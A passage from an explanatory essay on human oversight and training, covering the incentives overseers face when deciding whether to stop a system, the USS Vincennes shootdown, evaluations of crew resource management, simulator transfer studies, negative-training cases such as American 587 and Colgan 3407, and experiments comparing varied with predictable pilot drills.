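If a missed failure is 99 times as bad for an organisation as a needless stop, then C = 1, L = 99 and the threshold is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. The organisation should want its overseers to stop the system even when they are 98% sure nothing is wrong.

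The overseer may face very different consequences. Everyone knows who made a needless stop, and that person has to explain the lost work and may get a reputation for panicking. Designers, managers and everyone else on the shift may share the blame for a missed failure. If a missed failure is only four times as bad for the overseer as a needless stop, then C = 1, L = 4 and the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

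When the probability of failure is between 1% and 20%, stopping is better for the organisation, but not stopping is better for the overseer personally. The alarm in the earlier example, which was right about one time in 12, falls in this range, at about 8%. Ignoring it leads to an average loss of 8.2 for the organisation but only 0.3 for the overseer, while stopping leads to an average loss of 0.9 for each. An overseer who considered only their own interests would ignore every such alarm.

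Practice alone does not remove this difference. It may help overseers estimate the chance of failure more accurately or stop the system faster, but a well-drilled overseer who correctly estimates that chance at 8% still has the same reason to let the system run.

A rule that protects people who stop in good faith can reduce the difference. If it removed three-quarters of the personal penalty, C would fall from 1 to 0.25 and the threshold to about 6%, low enough for the overseer to act on the alarm. Lowering the threshold to 1% would require removing about 96% of the penalty. Many airlines have such a rule for pilots who abandon a landing and go around. The rule works only if staff believe it, and a single manager who punishes a needless stop could undo it. Drills may help a little if staff see managers thank people for stopping when nothing was wrong.

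Legal authority to stop a system does not provide this protection. The EU AI Act's articles on oversight do not cover how an employer should treat someone who halts a system needlessly.

### The USS Vincennes

The threshold also applies when the intervention itself can kill people. On 3 July 1988, in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft automatically, but the crew had to decide what each one was. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that what the crew remembered often differed from the ship's computer recordings.

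Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Vincennes was then in a gun battle with small Iranian boats, and standing orders told crews to treat any aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy. About three minutes into the flight, an operator saw an identification code that Iranian F-14 fighters had used, and announced it. He had left his equipment set to the airport's position while the airliner flew on, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The computer recorded only the airliner's code, which was different. But several of the crew heard "F-14" over their headsets, and one of them put that label on a large shared display.

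One officer noticed the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and told the captain and his air-warfare adviser that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this. Nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label. On a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, a crew member judged that the aircraft was an Iranian pilgrimage flight. A shipmate recalled that the two of them had told the officer directing the ship's weapons, but that officer did not remember being told.

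The captain had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but he held off. Inside 15 miles, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending. He updated the others in every gap in the radio traffic and was reportedly shouting by the end. The aircraft was actually climbing, as his own console would have shown. The air-warfare adviser also had the altitude on his console, but he passed the report to the captain without checking it and later said he "had no reason to doubt them". The captain, occupied with the boats and a jammed gun, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the threat.

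Two apparent safeguards did little to catch the error. The ship's air-warfare coordinator could have checked such reports, but the officer in that post was inexperienced, and the captain had moved much of the job to his adviser. The investigators, advised by Navy doctors, thought the petty officer saw the coordinator as weak and began to lead the team himself. They also thought he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain had also asked his superior to approve the attack. The superior told him to warn the aircraft first, but had no usable live data to check the ship's reports against, so his approval could add little protection.

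In the threshold rule, C here is the loss from shooting down a harmless aircraft. A captain who thought that killing 290 passengers was as bad as losing his ship should have fired only if he believed an attack was more likely than not. The false reports made an attack seem more likely, but senior officers disagreed about how much they mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings.

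The captain also had reason to fear waiting too long. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before, and commanders had since received clearer authority to fire first. Investigators found no negligence on Vincennes, but the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that they admitted the crew had made mistakes.

A general lack of practice doesn't explain the disaster well. The investigators judged the ship adequately trained, and the air-warfare adviser had served on it for five years and taken part in exercises in the same role. But the investigators recommended exercises that mixed airliners with attackers, for example by flying some target drones like commercial flights. That suggests crews had been practicing for a simpler kind of fight. They also suggested a change that required no practice, which was to let the large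 displays show an aircraft's altitude in addition to its position, course and speed.

### Training combat teams

The investigators asked the Navy to study how stress affected the crews of such ships. The Navy's main response was a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, by McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, traces the programme's origin to both Vincennes and Stark. The two crews made opposite errors, since the crew of Stark had not fired at an aircraft that then attacked them. Training crews only to be more cautious, or only to fire more quickly, would have made one of these errors more likely.

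*Making decisions under stress*, a book on the programme's first seven years, covers the training of individuals and teams, especially how to prepare individuals to work in complex teams. The programme also developed simulations, displays and software to support decisions. Its researchers built a mock-up of a ship's combat information centre with six linked consoles, where six-person teams made difficult decisions under fairly stressful conditions. The researchers recorded what each person did, studied the errors that teams typically made, and rated teamwork directly, including how well members shared information and whether they backed each other up.

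The researchers reported that training and decision aids each improved the performance of combat teams, and they spent two more years testing the two together. McCarthy and colleagues explain that by then the Navy had smaller crews and more overseas operations, so it wanted more of the training done on board ship.

These results come from simulated engagements. Warships shoot down airliners so rarely that comparing the number of cases before and after TADMUS could not show whether the training prevented any.

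### Crew resource management

Airlines began working on similar problems about a decade before the Vincennes disaster. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Red Alert* (2006), NASA researchers found that more than 60 US jet airliner accidents between 1968 and 1976 involved failures of decision making or leadership. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979. Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues write in *Whither CRM?* (2026) that the workshop is widely credited as the origin of crew resource management (CRM), and that it was a response to accidents blamed partly on authoritarian captains.

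CRM trains crews to use all the people, information and equipment they have. It teaches junior members to speak up, captains to listen, and the whole crew to share information and divide the work. Dividing the work matters because a crew can fail even when nobody is afraid to speak. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Airlines flight 401 became so absorbed in a suspected landing gear problem that nobody noticed the aircraft descending in time to stop it from crashing in the Florida Everglades.

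The earliest courses were taught mostly in classrooms and focused on personal attitudes, such as how assertive a co-pilot was. Later ones dealt with the whole crew, and by the mid-1990s airlines were combining CRM with technical training in simulators. *The evolution of Crew Resource Management training in commercial aviation* (1999) describes a further shift towards managing error, in which crews learn to avoid errors, catch those they make, and limit the harm from any they miss. On Vincennes, someone glancing at the altitude reading could have caught the false report of a descent. The paper also warns that CRM does not work equally well in every culture, so a course that works at one airline may not work at another.

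### What evaluations of the training found

Reviewers usually judge CRM training by whether trainees like it, learn from it and behave differently afterwards, and whether the organisation becomes safer. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training in aviation. Trainees generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved more as the courses intended.

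Salas and colleagues' follow-up, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), covered 28 accounts of the training in aviation, medicine, shipping, nuclear power and offshore oil. Trainees again responded well to it, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed within and between industries. Neither review could establish whether CRM had made organisations safer.

O'Connor and colleagues published another large review in 2008. Pollitt and colleagues write that trainees in the 2006 and 2008 reviews reported better attitudes and behaviour, but that neither review could determine the effect on safety. Trainees' reports are weak evidence of how they would act in an emergency, since someone can sincerely believe they would challenge a captain and then stay silent.

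CRM may prevent accidents even though evidence that it does is lacking. Serious airline accidents are rare, and because the law requires CRM training for flight and cabin crew, researchers have few untrained crews for comparison. If an airline had one serious accident every ten years and training prevented half of them, researchers would need many decades of records to be confident of the difference, and aircraft and procedures would change over that time. Surgical teams are easier to study because patients die often enough for researchers to compare death rates.

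Other industries have adopted CRM without much better evidence. *How Did Crew Resource Management Take-Off Outside of the Cockpit?* (Havinga, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) found 42 papers on CRM in shipping, nuclear power, oil and gas, and air traffic control. Only 15 qualified for its review of evaluations, and most of the evaluations had weak methods. Havinga and colleagues also expect published studies to favour the better programmes, because organisations are more likely to evaluate a carefully developed course and journals are more likely to publish a success.

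Results from older courses may not apply to current ones either. Pollitt and colleagues found few recent evaluations and reported complaints that CRM has become a "checkbox" exercise, which staff complete by sitting through recycled slides or clicking through a course alone. An online course can explain why a co-pilot should challenge a captain, but a co-pilot taking it alone can't practise doing so.

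Courses that concentrate on speaking up may also neglect how the rest of the crew listens. In *Safety Voice and Safety Listening During Aviation Accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) studied cockpit recordings from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Someone had voiced a safety concern in all but two of them, and the rest of the crew responded in varying ways. The sample contains only accidents, so it can't show how often speaking up prevents one, but it is strong evidence that a crew can crash even after someone has spoken up.

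*Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) examines these responses more closely in 45 cockpit transcripts. It concludes that when crew members engage with a concern, the team can build an accurate shared understanding of the danger, which may avert an accident. The captain of the Vincennes acknowledged the words "possible COMAIR" but did not engage with them. Trainers could have captains practise a fuller response, such as asking someone to read the altitude aloud from the screen.

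## What simulators teach and how the transfer is measured

Airline crews do much of this practice in simulators, where a captain can mishandle a warning without endangering anyone. Researchers have directly measured how well simulator practice of ordinary flying skills transfers to a real aircraft, but they can rarely do this for emergencies. There is also evidence that some simulator exercises have taught pilots the wrong response.

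### How a session runs

A simulator session usually consists of a briefing, one or more scenarios, and a debriefing. In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues followed this pattern when they had 45 airline pilots practise stall recoveries in the FAA's Boeing 737 simulator.

The briefing covered the manoeuvres, the recovery procedure and the scale the instructor would use to rate each attempt. A briefing gives the pilot and the instructor a shared standard. The pilot also learns what is about to go wrong, and so doesn't have to notice or diagnose it.

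Each pilot then flew each type of stall at least three times, continuing until the instructor had rated two recoveries adequate. Many did not recover adequately on their first attempt, so it was valuable that they could try again immediately.

An instructor can also freeze the simulator partway through an exercise. American Airlines adopted this method for teaching recovery from upsets, in which an aircraft tilts or pitches far beyond its normal range. The instructor puts the simulated aircraft into an upset, freezes it, and discusses the situation with the pilot before handing back control. The pilot has time to practise understanding the problem, but under much less pressure than in flight.

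The simulator's recordings can show mistakes the pilot didn't feel. While levelling off after a high-altitude stall, one pilot in the FAA study moved the controls so abruptly that the load on the aircraft changed by more than 1 g. Simulators can't reproduce such forces, so an instructor has to use the data to point them out.

In the debriefing, the instructor can find out why something went wrong. During a surprise stall, one pilot kept saying "get the nose down" without doing it. He said afterwards that he had known what to do but couldn't make himself do it. An instructor who had seen only the recording might have sent him back to study a procedure he already knew.

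### Which kinds of realism matter

A simulator can reproduce the physical details of a task without requiring the same thinking, and a less realistic-looking one can still require it. Pilots in a moving replica of a cockpit have little to diagnose if the instructor has told them what the fault is, while a puzzling fault on a desktop computer may take a lot of diagnosis.

Beginners can learn from very crude equipment. *Computer-based simulation as an adjunct to Ab initio flight training* (1998) compared student pilots who had practised on a personal computer with others who hadn't. Some used realistic flight controls and others only the keyboard, but both groups flew a real aircraft better than the students without computer practice. A keyboard can't teach the feel of the controls, so the benefit must have come from something else, such as knowing what to do next. Students who had used realistic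 controls did find the real flight less demanding.

Expensive motion systems may add little to simulator training. Walker, in *The Impact of Training Context on Performance in Simulator Based Aviation Training*, found that a moving seat made no significant difference to pilots' performance in 13 of 18 comparisons, worsened it in four and improved it in one. More detailed visuals helped with some aspects of every manoeuvre. Walker measured performance in simulators, so the results can't show which equipment best prepares people for a real aircraft. The Army Research Institute reviewed the research on helicopter simulators and concluded that the evidence does not support the common belief that a simulator must replicate the aircraft to train people well.

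Physical detail matters more when it is the cue a pilot must recognise, or when it determines whether a response works. Schroeder and colleagues asked nine test pilots who had stalled large aircraft to judge the simulator. Most thought the shaking was too weak, even though the team had already more than doubled it. One said that the shaking in a real stall is so violent that you can't read the instruments. A pilot who has felt only weak shaking in a simulator might not recognise a real stall.

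An inaccurate simulator can also make a poor technique look effective. In December 1996 the crew of an Airborne Express DC-8 deliberately stalled the plane on a test flight over Virginia, added power and failed to push the nose down. All six people on board died. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), a report on a later accident, notes that the company's simulator contributed to the 1996 crash. A stalled DC-8 in the simulator sank quickly with its nose high, while the real one also rolled sharply and pitched down. Roger Cox, a former NTSB investigator who knew one of the pilots, wrote in Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* that a senior manager had insisted on recovering from stalls with power, and that the simulator let this misconception persist.

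Simulators most need to reproduce the mental demands of an emergency when the hard part is working out what has happened. The co-pilots of Air France 447 had rehearsed the loss of airspeed readings, but without the many messages that came with the real failure. A better motion system would not have prepared them for those messages.

### The transfer effectiveness ratio

For routine skills, researchers can measure how much real practice a simulator replaces. They train one group only in the aircraft and another in both, then compare the flying time each group needs to reach the same standard:

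transfer effectiveness ratio = (aircraft hours without the simulator − aircraft hours with it) ÷ simulator hours

If students need 10 hours in the aircraft without a simulator, but only 7 after 5 hours in one, the ratio is (10 − 7) ÷ 5, or 0.6, so each simulator hour saves 36 minutes of flying. A ratio below 1 can still be worthwhile, since simulators are safer than aircraft and usually cheaper to run.

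Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, used the ratio to study beginners at the University of Illinois. They randomly assigned students to spend 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a simple ground trainer while learning to fly a light aircraft. The table shows the average results for those who passed their final flight check.

| Trainer hours | Aircraft hours | Ratio for all trainer hours | Ratio for the added hours only |
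|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved more than five hours of flying, while the last four saved about 40 minutes. The last column is therefore a better guide than the overall ratio when deciding whether to buy more trainer time.

At the time, an hour with an instructor cost $16 in the trainer and $22 in the aircraft, so another trainer hour paid for itself only if it saved at least 0.73 hours (16 ÷ 22) in the air. Povenmire and Roscoe estimated that additional trainer hours stopped saving that much between a student's fourth and fifth hours. At those prices, the average student cost about $934 to train with 3 hours in the trainer, $999 with none and $1,010 with 11.

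The pattern of diminishing returns is plausible, but the exact figures are uncertain. The table leaves out students who failed, and the failure rate ranged from one in 14 in the 3-hour group to seven in 17 in the 11-hour group. That difference could be due to chance, but the groups in the table may not be equally able. When Povenmire and Roscoe used repeated flight checks to estimate when each student had reached the standard, the average savings were similar, but the differences between groups could also have been due to chance.

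The ratio also depends on how people use the equipment. In a 1969 study by the same researchers, 11 hours in the same model of trainer saved 11 hours of flying, compared with about seven in the later study. They suspected that instructors were more enthusiastic when the trainers were new and later lost patience with the machines' frequent breakdowns.

Larger reviews support the idea that simulators help. In 1992 Hays and colleagues, working for the US Navy, examined 247 publications on simulators in pilot training and found 26 experiments with enough data to analyse together. According to Chief Learning Officer's *Simulation-Based Training*, 19 of these involved jet pilots, and more than 90% of their comparisons favoured training in both a simulator and an aircraft over training in an aircraft alone. This is good evidence of a benefit, but counting favourable comparisons doesn't measure its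 size. In *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers in university aviation*, Rantanen and Talleur later reviewed 19 studies spanning 56 years and found it hard to draw clear conclusions about how best to use ground trainers.

### Measuring transfer for emergencies

The ratio doesn't work for most emergencies because calculating it requires measuring performance in the real event. Airlines can't safely stall a passenger flight to test the crew, and real stalls are too rare and varied to use instead. Researchers usually train people in a simulator and then test them in a different simulator scenario, a method they call a quasi-transfer test.

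Schroeder and colleagues used this approach to find out how accurately a simulator must reproduce a stall. US airlines were about to start training pilots to recover from full stalls, but manufacturers didn't have flight data on full stalls for every type of aircraft. The team divided the 45 pilots into three groups of 15, each of which trained on a different computer model of the same 737:

- The existing model behaved mildly in a stall, with little tendency to roll.
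- The "representative" model was based on wind-tunnel data, calculations and a test pilot's advice.
- The "specific" model was based on flight tests that included hundreds of real stalls.

All the pilots then took a check on the specific model, which stood in for the real aircraft. On average, each group performed well, and instructors' ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. However, average recovery times at low altitude differed by 2.8 seconds between the groups trained on the two new models.

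Good instruction may therefore make up for an imperfect model, at least for the average pilot. But with only 15 pilots in each group, the study could have missed important differences, and the researchers did not calculate how large a difference it could reliably detect. They also thought a more demanding model might expose weaknesses in below-average pilots.

The test pilots disagreed about how demanding the models should be. Some thought one model rolled too much and would teach pilots to expect something the real aircraft doesn't do. Others said the aircraft occasionally does roll that much. Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing pilots both a typical stall and an extreme one.

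A quasi-transfer test can miss errors that the training and test simulators share. If both make a dangerous control movement look harmless, pilots can learn it in training, repeat it in the test and receive full marks, even though the training has made them more dangerous.

### American Airlines flight 587

Something like this may have contributed to the crash of American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300, on 12 November 2001. The plane had just taken off from New York when it hit turbulence in the wake of another jet. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals back and forth so hard that the force tore off the tail fin. According to the NTSB, all 260 people on board and five on the ground died.

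In 1997 the first officer had taken the airline's Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, which taught pilots to recover from upsets. Its classroom material described the rudder as the most effective way to control roll when the wings meet the air at a steep angle. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) also describes a simulator exercise that went as follows:

1. The instructor told the pilot that they were taking off behind a Boeing 747 and warned of wake turbulence.
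2. The simulated aircraft rolled about 10 degrees one way, then swung rapidly the other way.
3. The simulator disabled the pilot's roll and rudder controls until the aircraft had tilted 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed. Pilots did not know this, and instructors had told them to react quickly.
4. The controls came back over about a second, too late to stop the aircraft from tilting to 90 degrees or more.

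The airline wanted pilots to practise recovering from an extreme angle, so the simulator temporarily disabled the controls to stop them from preventing it. A pilot who pushed the controls as far as they would go during that time saw no harm from it, and was in the best position to recover when the controls started working again. In a real aircraft, the same movement would have had an immediate and powerful effect.

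The exercise also exaggerated the danger. When the NTSB reviewed reports of large airliners encountering wake turbulence, it found that pilots usually estimated their plane had tilted 30 degrees or less, and never more than 60.

After the accident, six pilots tried the exercise with different combinations of wheel and rudder. Across four methods, ranging from no rudder to full rudder, the average maximum tilt varied only from 104 to 107 degrees, so the exercise could hardly have taught a pilot which method was best. The simulator's pedals also moved too far at 240 knots, reaching between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees when they should have stopped at 7.9. Pilots could not have learned from them how little movement the real rudder needed at that speed.

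In May 1997 one of American's technical managers warned that it was "exceptionally dangerous" to teach pilots to use the rudder as the main control for roll in such recoveries. He also thought the simulator was likely to give them false confidence. That August, manufacturers and the FAA jointly told the airline that it was emphasising the rudder too much. American replied that it did not teach pilots to use the rudder first or on its own, and it added advice on gentle use to a training video. Pilots could therefore be told in class to use the rudder gently, then practise in a simulator where heavy use did no harm.

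There is some direct evidence that the programme affected the first officer. A captain who flew with him in 1997 recalled that he had responded to wake turbulence with rapid, full pedal movements and had said the programme taught him to. But he also overreacted in ways the programme didn't teach, such as abandoning a landing because of turbulence that didn't require it, and nobody knows how he would have flown without the training.

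The NTSB blamed his excessive use of the rudder and named the training and the design of the A300's rudder system as contributing factors. Learmount and Warwick report in *Safety board publishes study of 2001 American Airlines accident* that Airbus blamed the training, while American said studies had shown it was irrelevant. American still changed the exercise by dropping the story about a 747 and adding the freeze and discussion.

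### Colgan Air flight 3407

The crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 on 12 February 2009 raised concerns about stall training. The aircraft, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, slowed too much while approaching Buffalo, New York. The stick shaker went off and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The aircraft had not yet stalled, and the captain could have prevented a stall by lowering the nose and adding full power. Instead, he pulled back on the control column within a second, and the aircraft stalled.

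The Q400 also had a stick pusher, which moves the column forward to help the aircraft recover. It activated three times, and the captain pulled against it each time. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died.

Pilots at Colgan practised responding to a stall warning by adding power while holding their altitude, and some examiners failed anyone who strayed more than 100 feet from it. This method works before a stall, when the engines can still provide enough speed. Once the wings have stalled, the pilot must lower the nose and accept a loss of height, which pilots had earned good marks for avoiding.

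Cox argues that the captain's response fitted the goal he had learned of maintaining level flight. The NTSB judged it inconsistent with his training and more typical of startle and confusion. The NTSB's view seems stronger, because Colgan taught pilots to balance forward and backward pressure on the column, and the captain pulled hard enough to raise the nose. Soon after the accident, another Colgan captain whose stick shaker activated unexpectedly pushed forward, added full power and recovered. The case for blaming negative training is therefore weaker here than for flight 587, though rewarding pilots for holding altitude can't have helped.

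The evidence that the training was incomplete is much stronger. The NTSB identified three gaps:

- The simulator sessions never used a switch setting for icy conditions, which made the stall warning come earlier. The crew had this setting on.
- Pilots knew in advance which stalls they would fly.
- They flew the exercises by hand, so they never had to take over suddenly from the autopilot with the warning already active.

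All three could have been corrected without a more realistic simulator. Greater realism would have helped with teaching full stalls, which airlines had avoided partly because simulators reproduced them poorly. Colgan's syllabus also left out the stick pusher. One examiner said that about three-quarters of the pilots shown it in the simulator tried to overpower it, so the captain's reaction was probably common.

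After the accident, manufacturers and the FAA replaced the old procedure with one that puts lowering the nose ahead of adding power. Before the training described above, Schroeder and colleagues tested whether the 45 pilots would use it. They briefed the pilots on it, then surprised them with a stall during what they had called a familiarisation flight. All 45 recovered, but only 19 kept the nose down until the warning stopped, and only 10 followed the whole procedure. The researchers attribute the mistakes to years of practising the old method. Surprise could also explain many of them, since the pilots in Landman's earlier stall experiment made similar mistakes when surprised just after practising the correct procedure.

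### Flying past the stall warning

Pilots must learn to respond to the first stall warning, but to practise recovering from a full stall they may have to ignore several warnings. If they get used to ignoring alarms, the training could make them slower to react in flight. Because of this concern, Schroeder and colleagues switched off the stick shaker while pilots entered their practice stalls.

In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues tested this concern with 40 airline pilots. Half slowed the simulated aircraft themselves and, in most exercises, flew past at least one warning before recovering. The other half started from a paused simulation, studied the settings, and had to recover as soon as the instructor resumed the simulation. Both groups then faced a stall caused by a sudden gust while they were looking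 away from the main display to adjust the autopilot.

Pilots who had practised flying past warnings were no slower to react. They pushed the nose down after an average of 2.36 seconds, compared with 2.49 seconds for the other pilots. Given how much individual times varied, the training is unlikely to have slowed their reactions by more than about a fifth of a second.

The other results were mixed. In the surprise stall, pilots who had flown past the warnings pushed the nose down less forcefully than they had before training, while the other group showed no clear change. The gentler push could mean that they understood and controlled the situation better, or that they were hesitant. They also reported more time pressure, at 66 out of 100 compared with 53.

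On the other hand, they may have become better at recognising a stall. The researchers showed everyone six situations and asked which were stalls. Four of the 20 pilots who had started from paused simulations mistook the shaking caused by high speed for a stall, while none of the others did. The overall difference in scores could be due to chance, and the researchers compared so many measures that one or two apparent effects might be flukes.

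The test took place immediately after training and in the same simulator, so it can't rule out a bad habit that appears only in a real aircraft or after years of repetition. But it suggests that a short course can include full stalls without weakening pilots' response to alarms. Landman and colleagues recommend using both methods. Flying into a stall lets pilots see how it develops, as a live monitor would see a problem develop. A sudden handover lets them practise taking over a situation that has already gone wrong, as an incident responder must.

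## Predictable drills and surprise training for pilots

Even an accurate simulator can prepare pilots badly if they always know what is about to fail. Researchers have tested how pilots trained this way cope when a familiar failure happens in an unfamiliar way, and whether less predictable practice prepares them better.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

In an experiment published in 2013, Casner, Geven and the airline pilot Kent Williams tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots first faced emergencies as they had practised them in training, and all 18 responded correctly every time, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). They then faced the same emergencies in situations that training didn't usually include, and often struggled or made critical errors.

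Diarra and colleagues list the emergencies as a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on takeoff. They report that when surprised, the pilots responded more slowly and made more mistakes in the procedures. Casner's team didn't measure heart rate or other signs of stress, so startle may also have contributed.

The pilots knew the procedures, since they had carried them out perfectly in the familiar versions. Geven attributes their difficulty to standard drills, which leave out practice at recognising an emergency in its many forms. The unfamiliar versions may also have been harder. Landman's stall experiment avoided that problem by giving each pilot the same stall with and without warning, and it also found a large drop in performance when there was no warning. An airline that saw only its pilots' results in familiar drills would not see this weakness.

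Simulator sessions may also make pilots look faster than they are. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* reports that David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, thinks a response that takes 5 to 10 seconds in a simulator might take twice as long in a real aircraft. Flight recorders from eight real rejected takeoffs showed that pilots took 4.1 to 9.2 seconds to react, with an average of 6.5. These events are not directly comparable with the MCAS failures on the 737 MAX, but even the fastest pilot took longer than the three or four seconds that Boeing reportedly assumed they would need.

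### Half an hour of varied practice

An experiment at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands tested whether unpredictable practice would improve pilots' performance. *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance* (van Oorschot, 2017) describes the design. The thesis includes 21 airline pilots, but the published results cover 20, with ten in each of two groups. They flew a simulated Piper Seneca, a light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them.

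Most of the practice was about uneven thrust. When one engine fails, the other turns and rolls the aircraft towards the failed engine. The pilot can counter this with the controls, which become less effective as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, the Seneca's controls can't counter high power from the working engine. Adding power, a natural response to flying too slowly, can then make the pilot lose control.

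Every pilot flew 14 practice runs, lasting about 30 minutes in all. In six, an engine failed around takeoff. In the other eight, the pilot flew an approach and passed low over the runway with either a jammed rudder or a failed engine.

The ten pilots in the predictable group knew before they started what would fail and how to respond. They practised one kind of failure repeatedly before moving to the next. The ten in the varied group knew only that something would go wrong. Their runs were grouped in pairs, and they learned what the failure was and how to handle it after the first run of each pair. The failures came in mixed order, and their timing, the wind and the visibility varied.

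In the main test, the right engine gradually lost more than half its power during takeoff. The left engine then faltered for three seconds, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised an engine failure and a rudder failure separately but never together, and had not practised landing with an engine failure.

| Measure | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
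| Pilots who landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine on slowing to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the final stage in which pilots used uneven power to help steer | 46% | 18% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |
| Average time to name the rudder failure | 10.9 seconds | 24.1 seconds |

Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air, and four landed off the runway, compared with one in the varied group. Three pilots in the predictable group had added power when the aircraft stopped responding to the controls, which made matters worse.

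The varied group had apparently learned how the aircraft behaved with uneven thrust, which they could apply to a landing they had never tried. They managed power and speed better and rated the events easier to understand (3.95 out of 5, against 3.10). Faster recognition doesn't seem to explain the difference in landings, since the two groups took about equally long to name the engine failure. The large gap in times for the rudder failure could be due to chance, because only five pilots in one group and seven in the other named it correctly.

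The benefit did not extend to a different kind of problem. In another test, the airspeed display fell further and further below the true speed after takeoff. The varied group identified the fault in 118 seconds on average and the predictable group in 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This resembles the result with planted letters, where practice at finding one letter did not help people find another.

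Like Bainbridge, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that fixed procedures can't cover every case. They expect procedures to become less adequate as aircraft grow more complex, and want training to make pilots more adaptable. The Delft pilots did adapt, but only within the subject they had practised. Longer or broader training might produce a more general skill, but the Delft experiment provides no evidence that it would.

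The experiment was also small, with ten pilots in each group, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The true rate of successful landings could be anywhere from 56% to almost 100% after varied practice, and from 3% to 56% after predictable practice. The researchers moved three pilots into the predictable group to balance the groups. Two were instructors and the third had long experience of light twin-engined aircraft, so the move should have helped that group if it had any effect.

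van Oorschot writes that the team designed the predictable training to resemble potentially bad practice in the industry. An airline whose training already varies would presumably gain less. The pilots also took the test in the same session as the practice, so the results can't show whether the benefit would last until a real emergency months later.

### Why harder practice can transfer better

Pilots in the varied group took longer to identify failures during practice because nobody had told them what to expect. Three of them also lost control of the aircraft's roll in a practice run. Experiencing the danger may have helped them later, but the difference in landings between the groups remained statistically significant when the researchers excluded those three.

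Suppose a trainee practises engine failures in which the left engine always fails. The aircraft swings left, and pressing the right-hand pedal corrects it. The trainee can succeed every time by pressing that pedal at the first sign of trouble, without checking which way the aircraft is turning. In service, about half of engine failures will be in the right engine, and the same response will then make the turn worse. The drill is therefore negative training, even though the simulator copied the aircraft perfectly.

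Now suppose another trainee has practised failures on either side and responds correctly 80% of the time, both in practice and in service. The trainee who always presses the right-hand pedal scores 100% in practice but 50% in service. These figures are invented, but they show how an organisation that chooses its training by practice scores could pick the worse programme.

Varying the wind and the timing and side of the failure helps trainees learn which signs reliably indicate the fault and which only happened to accompany it in one exercise. Mixing different failures also makes them choose a response each time, rather than choosing once and repeating it as they do when the same failure comes up ten times in a row. Mathematics teachers similarly mix types of problem in a homework set so that students can't assume the last method will work again.

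van Oorschot cites an earlier experiment by Huet and colleagues that shows the same pattern. People who practised under varied conditions scored lower during four days of training than people who practised under constant conditions. But their scores fell less when they took a test of transfer.

Harder practice isn't automatically better, though. A beginner who doesn't know how to respond to an engine failure may learn little from facing six unannounced versions of it. The Delft team left open when to introduce variety in a pilot's training and how much to use.

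### Routines for the first seconds

No training programme can include every failure, so some researchers teach pilots a short routine to use when they don't know what is happening. Older decision routines, such as DODAR, start with diagnosis, which a startled pilot may be unable to do. Newer ones, such as "breathe, analyse, decide", begin by steadying the pilot or the aircraft.

Gillen (2016), in *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions*, tested a routine with 40 two-pilot crews from a large US airline. *Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) describes the steps, which the pilots call out to each other: put the nose on the horizon, set the power to 80%, level the wings, and analyse what is wrong. The crew then decides what to do. The first three steps should keep most aircraft flying safely for a while, whatever the fault. On flight 447, lowering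 the nose to the horizon at once would have stopped the climb that led to the stall.

Twenty-one crews received a briefing and an hour of simulator practice with the routine, and 19 did not. Half of the 40 crews were then flying at high altitude when ice blocked the airspeed probes, the automatic flight systems disconnected and a stall indication came on briefly. The others were approaching Newark with limited fuel when a landing gear warning forced them to abandon the landing.

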